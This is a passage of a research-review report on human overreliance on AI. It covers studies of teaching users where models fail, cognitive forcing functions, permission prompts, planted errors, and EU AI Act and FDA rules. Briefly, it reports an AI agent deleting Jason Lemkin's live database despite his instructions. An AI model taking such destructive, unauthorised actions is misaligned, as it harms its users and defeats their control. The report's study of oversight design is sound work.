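| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
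| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and on-screen advice, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI and on-screen advice, after lessons | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On the traffic-light task, people who had taken the lessons were 5.4 percentage points more accurate (*p* = 0.042) and also faster than those who hadn't. People and the AI were about equally good at this task, so knowing which to trust on a given photo could help a lot.

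It is less clear whether the descriptions of failure patterns caused the improvement. Another group scored 80.4% after practising on examples with feedback on their answers but no descriptions. This was not significantly better than having no lessons, so Mozannar and colleagues infer that practice alone doesn't explain the gain. But scores for the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

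The lessons made no significant difference on the exam questions. But the uncertainty in the scores implies an interval of roughly −5 to +4 points for their effect, so they could have helped almost as much as they did with traffic lights.

Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons brought no improvement because the AI was much better than the participants and because its explanations often expressed uncertainty, which already showed people when to be careful. Everyone in the experiment, with or without lessons, had also read a summary of the AI's accuracy, so the comparison shows only what the lessons added to that summary.

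Displaying the advice next to each case worked no better than teaching it beforehand. On traffic-light photos, people who had taken the lessons pressed the button to use the AI's answer 66.5% of the time when the advice was displayed, compared with 25.5% when it wasn't. They were slightly less accurate with the advice displayed.

### Looking for patterns to teach

Stringham and colleagues wanted to know why the lessons had failed on the exam questions. Perhaps the LLM's errors had no pattern, or the program had described the patterns badly, or accuracy was the wrong thing to measure.

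To check for patterns, they grouped questions by labels people had already given them, such as the exam subject or the skill a school maths problem required. They counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least a third of the questions wrong.

| Model | Questions | Groups worth teaching | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Maths exams | 5 | 100% |
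| GPT-3.5-turbo | Health exams | 2 | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | School maths | 5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | School maths | 1 | 11.2% |

So there were patterns to teach, but some of these figures are less encouraging than they look. The 100% for maths exams means that GPT-3.5-turbo was bad at every maths subject, which could be taught in one sentence. With GPT-4o, only one group qualified, and someone who recognised and correctly solved every problem in it would avoid only 11.2% of the errors. With better models, there may be less to teach. A lower threshold would include more of their errors, but people would then have to learn more patterns, each giving them less reason to avoid the AI.

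The program's descriptions were a more likely cause of the failure. Stringham and colleagues compared four automatic methods by how well their descriptions matched the known groups. Another LLM graded each match from 1 to 5, and its grades agreed closely with a person's. The simplest method was to give GPT-4o a list of the model's errors and ask what they had in common. It scored between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and the questions, while the method Mozannar and colleagues used scored between 2.4 and 3.1.

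A score of 4 generally meant that a description was detailed enough to teach, while descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important. For abstract algebra, the simplest method's description mentioned "field extensions, eigenvectors, or cyclic groups", while the older method's referred to "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning". A student can see whether a question mentions eigenvectors, but almost any maths question might count as complex.

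The grades measure only whether a method found the known patterns. A method could score highly and still describe several patterns that don't exist, and people would then learn to avoid the AI where it works well.

### Predicting failures

Stringham and colleagues then tested whether people could learn to predict when an LLM would fail. For each of 20 exam questions, 20 participants said whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then took lessons based on the descriptions from the 2023 study and saw the same questions again. They didn't have to answer the questions themselves.

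Eighteen of the 20 participants improved (*p* = 0.0009), and the effect was large by the usual standard (*d* = 0.88). People without a graduate-level background in computer science gained 20 percentage points on average, and the others gained 11. However, scores after the lessons were still as low as 25%, and average scores fell on four subjects.

This is weaker evidence than the *p*-value suggests. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whom the researchers recruited after most of the online workers in a pilot gave unusable responses. The study had no control group, and participants saw the same questions twice, so they might have improved somewhat without any lessons. The lessons were about GPT-3.5-turbo, so the study doesn't show whether people can learn the failure patterns of current models.

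The scoring may also exaggerate the improvement. Participants were supposed to recognise that some questions matched none of the descriptions. Their score on these questions rose from 0% to 63%, but they couldn't have answered them correctly before the lessons because they hadn't yet seen the descriptions. If there were five such questions out of 20, as the paper's account suggests, they added about 16 points to the average score (63 × 5/20). The total gain was between 11 and 20 points, so these questions may explain most or all of it.

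Stringham and colleagues also judged people's choices "based on the onboarding". A high score may therefore show that people learned the advice, even where the advice was wrong about the LLM.

### Descriptions next to the case

People don't have to remember a failure pattern if its description appears when they need it. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 online workers, who had to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some had help from an AI, and some had the AI's help along with short descriptions of its weaknesses.

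The simulated AI was right on 95% of ordinary cases but only 40% and 20% of the cases in two special groups, such as pictures of two similar woodpeckers. For these cases, the third set of participants saw a message such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

People who had both the AI and the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone, by 6 to 22 points on the reviews and 0 to 16 points on the birds. On the satellite images, people working alone were already about 90% accurate, and the AI made no significant difference with or without the descriptions.

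These comparisons combine the effect of the descriptions with the effect of having an AI at all. On all three tasks, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between people who had the AI with descriptions and people who had the AI alone. The researchers had also told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, when it was right on only 73% of the cases they saw. The descriptions therefore corrected a false impression that the researchers had created.

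Describing the AI's weakness helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart on their own, but did significantly worse when they saw the AI's wrong answers. The description restored their accuracy by giving them a reason to use the skill they already had.

The descriptions didn't help on the fake reviews that the AI often got wrong. People working alone were right on only 56% of reviews overall, so their own judgment was little help when they knew the AI was unreliable. They could have done better by choosing the opposite of the AI's answer. A review is either real or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Telling people to do this would probably have made the descriptions more useful.

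Cabrera and colleagues also found signs that people relied more on the AI for cases without a description. That was sensible because the AI was right in 95% of those cases. It would be dangerous if the developers had found only some of the AI's weaknesses, since people might take a missing description as a sign that an answer is safe. The descriptions had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI.

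In *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*, Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin (2025) tried telling people what they and the AI were each good at. Showing only the AI's uncertainty improved neither people's mental models nor their performance with the AI. Adding guidance about people's and the AI's strengths made people significantly better at relying on themselves when they were right to do so, but their overall performance improved only "to some extent".

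The guidance covered people's abilities as well as the AI's, which may matter. The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) concludes that people systematically lack the self-knowledge to delegate well.

### How a system works and when it fails

Lessons could instead explain how a system works and leave people to infer where it will fail. *From Use to Oversight*, published in April 2026, reports an experiment in which such an explanation may have done harm.

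Forty-eight people wrote a job cover letter using an AI assistant that suggested sentences. Half first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it produced suggestions, for example that an LLM generates a list and the software then filters it. The researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

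People who watched the longer video scored better on questions about how the assistant worked. But their letters contained more mistakes for their length (*d* = 0.67), and they accepted more flawed suggestions. They also found the assistant somewhat easier to use, but this difference was not significant after correcting for multiple tests. The researchers suggest that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much.

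The result could also have other causes. Two-thirds of the people who watched the short video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of those who watched the long one. The researchers found no sign that this explained which suggestions people accepted, but a study of 48 people could easily miss such an effect. The longer video may also have tired people. In the researchers' pilot with eight people, the difference went the other way, with mistakes in 22% of the suggestions accepted after the short video and 11% of those accepted after the long one.

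The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that explaining a system makes people careless. It gives no evidence that the explanation made participants more careful, which the researchers had expected it to do. Most participants in both groups noticed that the assistant made mistakes, and people can correct a misspelt word without knowing how an LLM works.

Knowing how a system works helps only if people can use that knowledge to predict how it will fail. Someone who knows that a chatbot composes text instead of looking it up can work out that it might invent a citation. But nobody could work out from this that a particular model will fail at one kind of fraction problem and succeed at another. A description of the failure is easier to use. For example, the drivers who had learned specific limits of their cruise control reacted sooner when the system reached those limits.

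Knowledge of how a system works stays useful longer than knowledge of where it fails. Chatbots still compose text, for example, but a list of the problems that GPT-3.5-turbo got wrong is now of little use. None of these experiments directly compared the two kinds of lesson.

### Why knowledge may not reduce errors

Someone who has learned a failure pattern correctly may still apply it to the wrong cases. Stringham and colleagues' results by subject suggest that this happened often.

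| Subject of the question | Correct choices before lessons | Correct choices after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary maths | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Computer science | 33% | 33% |
| Statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The lessons mentioned the first three subjects directly but none of the last four. Participants had learned that the LLM did well on questions about sociology, and they seem to have assumed that sociology included moral scenarios. They predicted failure on 16 of the moral scenarios questions before the lessons and on only three afterwards. They also seem to have applied a warning about maths to statistics and machine learning. Each subject had few responses, so the percentages are rough.

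Drivers in earlier experiments also gradually forgot limits that they didn't encounter. Stringham and colleagues tested participants in the same session as the lessons, so they didn't measure this kind of forgetting. An LLM's users may have more to remember than drivers do. The exam-question lessons in the 2023 study covered seven groups of questions, for just one model and a limited set of subjects.

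A person who remembers and recognises the pattern may still have no better way to do the task. Participants in the exam experiment answered only 52.8% of questions correctly without the AI. The AI would be right on two-thirds of a group of questions that just met the 0.5 threshold, so if participants were about as accurate on the questions the AI found hard, they would do worse by ignoring it on that group. Stringham and colleagues describe helping people in this position as an open problem.

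Finally, the model may change. On school maths, GPT-3.5-turbo had five groups of problems above the threshold and GPT-4o had only one. Someone who learned all five and then switched to GPT-4o would avoid the AI on at least four kinds of problem that no longer met the threshold. Developers could repeat the search for patterns after each update and send users new descriptions, as Cabrera and colleagues propose, but users would also have to unlearn the old ones.

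### What a decisive trial would measure

A decisive trial would use a current model with its natural errors and randomly assign people to one of four lessons of equal length. The first group would learn when the model fails, the second would learn how it works, the third would practise with feedback but get no descriptions of its failures, and the fourth would get only a general warning. Comparing the first and third groups would show whether the descriptions themselves help, which the traffic-light experiment left unclear.

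The trial would need to follow each step from the lesson to the final result:

- **Prediction:** whether people can tell, on new questions, where the model will be wrong. Researchers would compare their predictions with the model's actual answers.
- **Behaviour:** whether people then check the answer, do the task themselves or ask someone else, and whether they still accept the model's right answers.
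- **Outcome:** how many final answers are wrong, how much harm those errors would do, and how much time people spent.

If people's predictions improved but their behaviour didn't, time or effort might be the obstacle. If their behaviour improved but outcomes didn't, they probably lacked a better alternative. The trial should therefore let some participants look things up or consult an expert, and should include both beginners and professionals.

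The trial would also need far more people than the studies so far. The exam experiment seems to have had about 50 people per group. If scores varied as much as they did there, a trial would need over 500 per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement. Researchers would then retest the same people after several weeks of ordinary use, and again after a model update, to find out how long the benefit lasts and whether old lessons start to cause errors.

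## What can designers and regulators do besides informing users?

Lessons about an AI's weaknesses help only the users who remember and apply them. Designers can instead try to make a system safe for people who misunderstand it. A microwave oven switches off when someone opens the door, so its owner doesn't need to know that microwaves can burn skin.

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, applies this idea to systems it classes as high-risk. The current text of *Article 9*, published by the European Commission, requires the companies that develop these systems to reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, control the risks they can't eliminate, and give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the systems.

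However, no design removes the need for users to understand the system's limits. A microwave oven has a few known dangers, but a chatbot can fail at almost any task, so its designers can't build a guard for each failure. Safeguards can also surprise users, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. People who see no point in a safeguard may defeat it, as some Tesla drivers did by hanging weights on the steering wheel so that the car would detect a hand.

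### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists or compulsory pauses, interrupt quick decisions so that people think them through. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such functions with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photos of meals, chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates, and picked a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

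Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion immediately with an explanation, and one also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. In the three forcing designs, people had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to replace. The last column is calculated from the other two.

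| | All questions | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | 40% |
| Ordinary designs | 56% | 8% | 72% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed its choice of ingredient 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. The forcing designs gave people no new information about the AI, so the drop is evidence that some overreliance comes from a wish to save effort, not from a wrong belief. But people with no AI still did much better on these questions.

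Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because people also rejected more good advice. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. If those effects were the same for any AI, forcing would lower overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 79% of the time (19 ÷ 24). This threshold is rough because the 5-point loss comes from rounded averages and could be due to chance.

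People also rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). A 30-second wait would add 50 minutes a day for someone who handles 100 cases. The benefits were uneven. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups did get better at choosing the ingredient.

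Later studies found similar trade-offs. Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who had to record their own findings before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Bo, Wan and Anderson tested advice that only implied the answer, and it also generally failed to make people's reliance more appropriate. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and reduce people's performance or trust.

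Requiring users to think through a problem before accepting the AI's answer makes the most sense when the AI is often wrong, the user is good at the task alone, or following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

### Declining and blocking

A system can also decline to give advice that people shouldn't follow. In the earlier illustration, a user who believes the AI is 95% accurate on everything gets 84 tasks right. If the AI declines all 20 unusual tasks, the same user gets 93 right, as many as someone who knows exactly where the capability boundary lies.

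A real system will sometimes decline the wrong tasks. If it declines 15 of the 20 unusual tasks and 8 of the 80 routine ones, the user gets about 90 of the 100 tasks right. Declining also helps only when the user has a better alternative. The AI gets 40% of the unusual tasks right, so a user who gets only 20% of them right without it would do worse when it declined them. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses medical questions may protect people who can see a doctor but harm those who can't.

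There is some evidence that having an AI hand over cases to clinicians can work in medicine. Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) tested CoDoC, a tool that uses an AI's confidence to decide whether to accept its reading of a scan or pass the scan to a clinician. On past breast-screening data from the UK, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 25% compared with standard screening, without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. This was a simulation, so it doesn't show how clinicians would behave if they received only the cases that were hard for the AI.

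Chatbots are harder to limit in this way because they have no fixed range of tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that LLMs released up to 2023 were only slightly more likely to decline hard questions than easy ones.

Handing control back to a driver can be dangerous because the driver needs time to work out what is happening. UN rules for cars that drive themselves on motorways normally give the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself, but driver assistance systems don't guarantee that time.

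A manufacturer can also prevent a system from operating outside the conditions it was designed for. The US National Transportation Safety Board recommended this for driver assistance in 2017, after a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. Tesla replied that such limits don't apply to a system that a driver must supervise, because the driver decides where it is safe to use. But many drivers don't know where it is safe. Blocking does, however, also stop attentive drivers from using the system in places where they could manage it safely.

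Designers can block an AI agent from doing some kinds of damage by not giving it access to systems such as a live database, like the one Jason Lemkin's agent deleted.

### Watching the driver

Cars monitor drivers mainly through steering wheel sensors that detect hands and cameras that track the driver's head or eyes. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives a warning and may eventually slow down or switch off driver assistance. EU rules that took effect in July 2024 require new car models to warn distracted drivers, whatever those drivers believe the car can do.

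Many driver assistance systems have had weak safeguards. In March 2024, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated the safeguards of 14 such systems, including how well they monitored drivers. It rated 11 as poor, two as marginal and one as acceptable.

Even good monitoring only addresses inattention, and many drivers on the Volvo researchers' test track crashed with their eyes on the road. A camera can detect where a driver is looking but not whether the driver expects the car to brake. Drivers who overestimate the car's abilities therefore need another safeguard, such as automatic brakes that work for the obstacle ahead.

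### Asking before an irreversible step

Designers can make an agent ask for permission before it deletes files, sends money or does anything else that is hard to undo. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* says the risk of overreliance is higher when an AI can act without giving people a chance to review the action. It lists confirmation messages among its possible remedies, but warns that many measures against overreliance can backfire and tells product teams to test them on users.

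People may stop reading messages that appear too often. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the users weren't necessarily careless. But someone who expects to approve nearly every request has little reason to examine the next one.

If an agent asks for permission 200 times in a day and a person spends five seconds on each request, the reviews take about 17 minutes. If the agent asks only before the 10 steps that can't be undone, the person can spend 100 seconds on each in the same time. Developers can also reduce the number of requests by confining an agent to files and websites where it can do little damage. Anthropic said in October 2025 that this cut permission requests by 84% in its own use.

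There is little experimental evidence on how much damage is prevented by requiring a person to confirm an agent's actions. The requirement works only if the software enforces it, and Lemkin's instructions to his agent couldn't enforce anything. The person must also understand what they are approving, so telling them which database is affected and that it holds live customer records is more useful than showing them only a command. Backups may be better, because they help even when the person approves the wrong thing.

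### Planting errors

People miss more errors when errors are rare, which is a problem for anyone who checks an accurate AI. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in images of cluttered objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Airport security software partly addresses the problem of screeners missing rare threats by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then telling screeners whether they spotted them. An organisation could do the same with AI output, for example by planting 40 errors among 1,000 answers that contain about 10 real ones. This would raise the error rate from 1% to about 5%, and checkers would learn how many of the planted errors they missed.

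Planted errors can also show roughly how many real errors a checker misses. A checker who catches 30 of 40 planted errors probably catches about 75% of similar errors. If they also find 6 real errors, there were probably about 8, and they missed about 2. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

Related experiments suggest that feedback could make people more careful. Russell and colleagues found that drivers became more attentive after a staged surprise, and Shaw and Nave found that people rejected more wrong answers when they received payments and feedback. Neither study isolated the effect of feedback.

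Planting fake errors in an AI's output takes up checkers' time and may lead them to reject good advice because the AI seems worse than it is. The organisation must also remove every planted error that a checker misses. A hospital could safely plant errors in an AI's readings of old scans, but planting a wrong diagnosis in a current patient's record would be reckless.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties on user understanding cover high-risk systems, such as AI used in education, asylum decisions or certain medical devices. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The Act calls a company that develops a system a "provider" and an organisation that uses one a "deployer", but a person who uses a chatbot for private purposes is neither.

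Article 13 requires providers to give deployers clear and comprehensible instructions. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must include:

- the system's intended purpose
- its tested accuracy, and known circumstances that could change it
- foreseeable uses, including misuses, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- its performance for particular groups of people, when appropriate
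- the measures that allow people to oversee it.

This information is more useful than an average accuracy figure because it covers some of the conditions in which a system performs badly. But the instructions go to the deployer, such as a hospital, and the doctors who use the system may never read them.

The European Commission's *Article 14* says that providers must enable the people who oversee a system, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limitations, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control.

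From 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act required providers and deployers of all AI systems to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty from 27 July 2026. Companies must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee any particular level for anyone. One of the regulation's stated reasons is the burden on smaller companies.

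The Omnibus also delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. As of December 2026, Articles 9, 13 and 14 do not yet apply.

| Type of system | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Systems in listed areas such as education and asylum | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
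| Systems meant for public authorities, even if already in use | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards explaining how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had been published.

### Can anyone enforce awareness?

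Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They warn that providers may treat it as a duty to tell people that automation bias exists. The experiments on general notices suggest that telling them would change little.

They argue for a stricter reading of Article 14. It says that people must be able to oversee a system "effectively", so a provider should have to check whether its measures work. But the deployer controls many causes of automation bias, such as tiredness and heavy workloads, while the Act's explicit duty about awareness of the bias falls on the provider. Deployers have a separate duty to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

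Proving a violation would be difficult. One bad decision doesn't show automation bias, because a person can make the same mistake for other reasons. It may also be unclear whether the decision was bad. For example, a hiring system might invite four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's 80% fairness standard. A manager who accepts the list may have relied too much on the system, or may have concluded that the selection was fair. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what training people received or how quickly they approved decisions.

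Article 14 mentions overreliance but not underreliance, so a provider might comply by making people suspicious of everything. Tests with planted errors would give better evidence than a signed training form, especially if they also measured how much correct advice people rejected.

### US rules on clinical software

In the US, some software that helps clinicians make decisions doesn't count as a medical device and so escapes device regulation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) traces this exclusion to the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

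1. It doesn't analyse medical images or certain other medical signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they needn't rely mainly on the software.

Software that reads mammograms therefore remains a device, as does software that gives patients a diagnosis directly.

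On 6 January 2026, the FDA, which regulates medical devices, replaced its 2022 guidance with a revised interpretation of these conditions (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). The agency's commissioner said the change would "cut unnecessary regulation", but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that many existing policies remain. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) notes that the FDA didn't seek public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

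Commentators describe differently how the FDA's 2026 guidance on clinical decision support treats automation bias. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* says the FDA removed a discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions that could previously have disqualified software. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* says the guidance still warns about automation bias and treats software for urgent decisions as a device. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* helps reconcile these accounts by showing that the FDA deleted urgency from its explanation of the third condition but kept several examples that classify software for urgent decisions as a device.

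The fourth condition requires more than a disclaimer, because the software must give clinicians something they can check. But clinicians don't always catch mistakes in recommendations they can check, as a trial of doctors trained to use AI by Qazi and colleagues showed.

### Exaggerated claims

Consumer law can stop companies from creating false expectations. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them. Companies must also have evidence for factual claims before they make them.

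DoNotPay, for example, sold subscriptions to a chatbot it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. An order the FTC finalised in February 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, tell past subscribers about the service's limits, and stop claiming without evidence that the service performed like a real lawyer. The company settled without admitting liability, so no court ruled on the allegations. Tesla contested the California case over its product names, and the state's DMV found the names misleading.

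These cases show that regulators can correct specific claims, but neither order required evidence that customers then used the product more safely. Consumer law also has little effect on beliefs that don't come from advertising, such as what people infer about a chatbot after watching it solve a hard problem.

### What companies must prove

| Rule | What it requires | Proof that users understood? | Proof that users made fewer errors? |
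|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Support for AI literacy | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Safer design, and tests of the system against set thresholds | No | Not explicitly |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Comprehensible instructions | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A system that people can oversee effectively | Arguably | Arguably |
| US exclusion for clinical software | A basis for recommendations that clinicians can review | No | No |
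| US consumer law | Evidence for claims, and no misleading ones | No, but how customers would interpret a claim matters | No |

Regulators could require a test for the instructions that come with an AI system, similar to the EU's test for the leaflets in medicine packets. EU rules require these leaflets to reflect consultations with patients. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a leaflet passes if 90% of participants can find a piece of information and 90% of those can show that they understand it.

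A test like that would reveal gaps in people's knowledge but not inert knowledge, like that of the pilots who understood the automatic throttle but didn't apply what they knew. To detect inert knowledge, a regulator would have to ask for results from realistic tasks in which the system sometimes fails.
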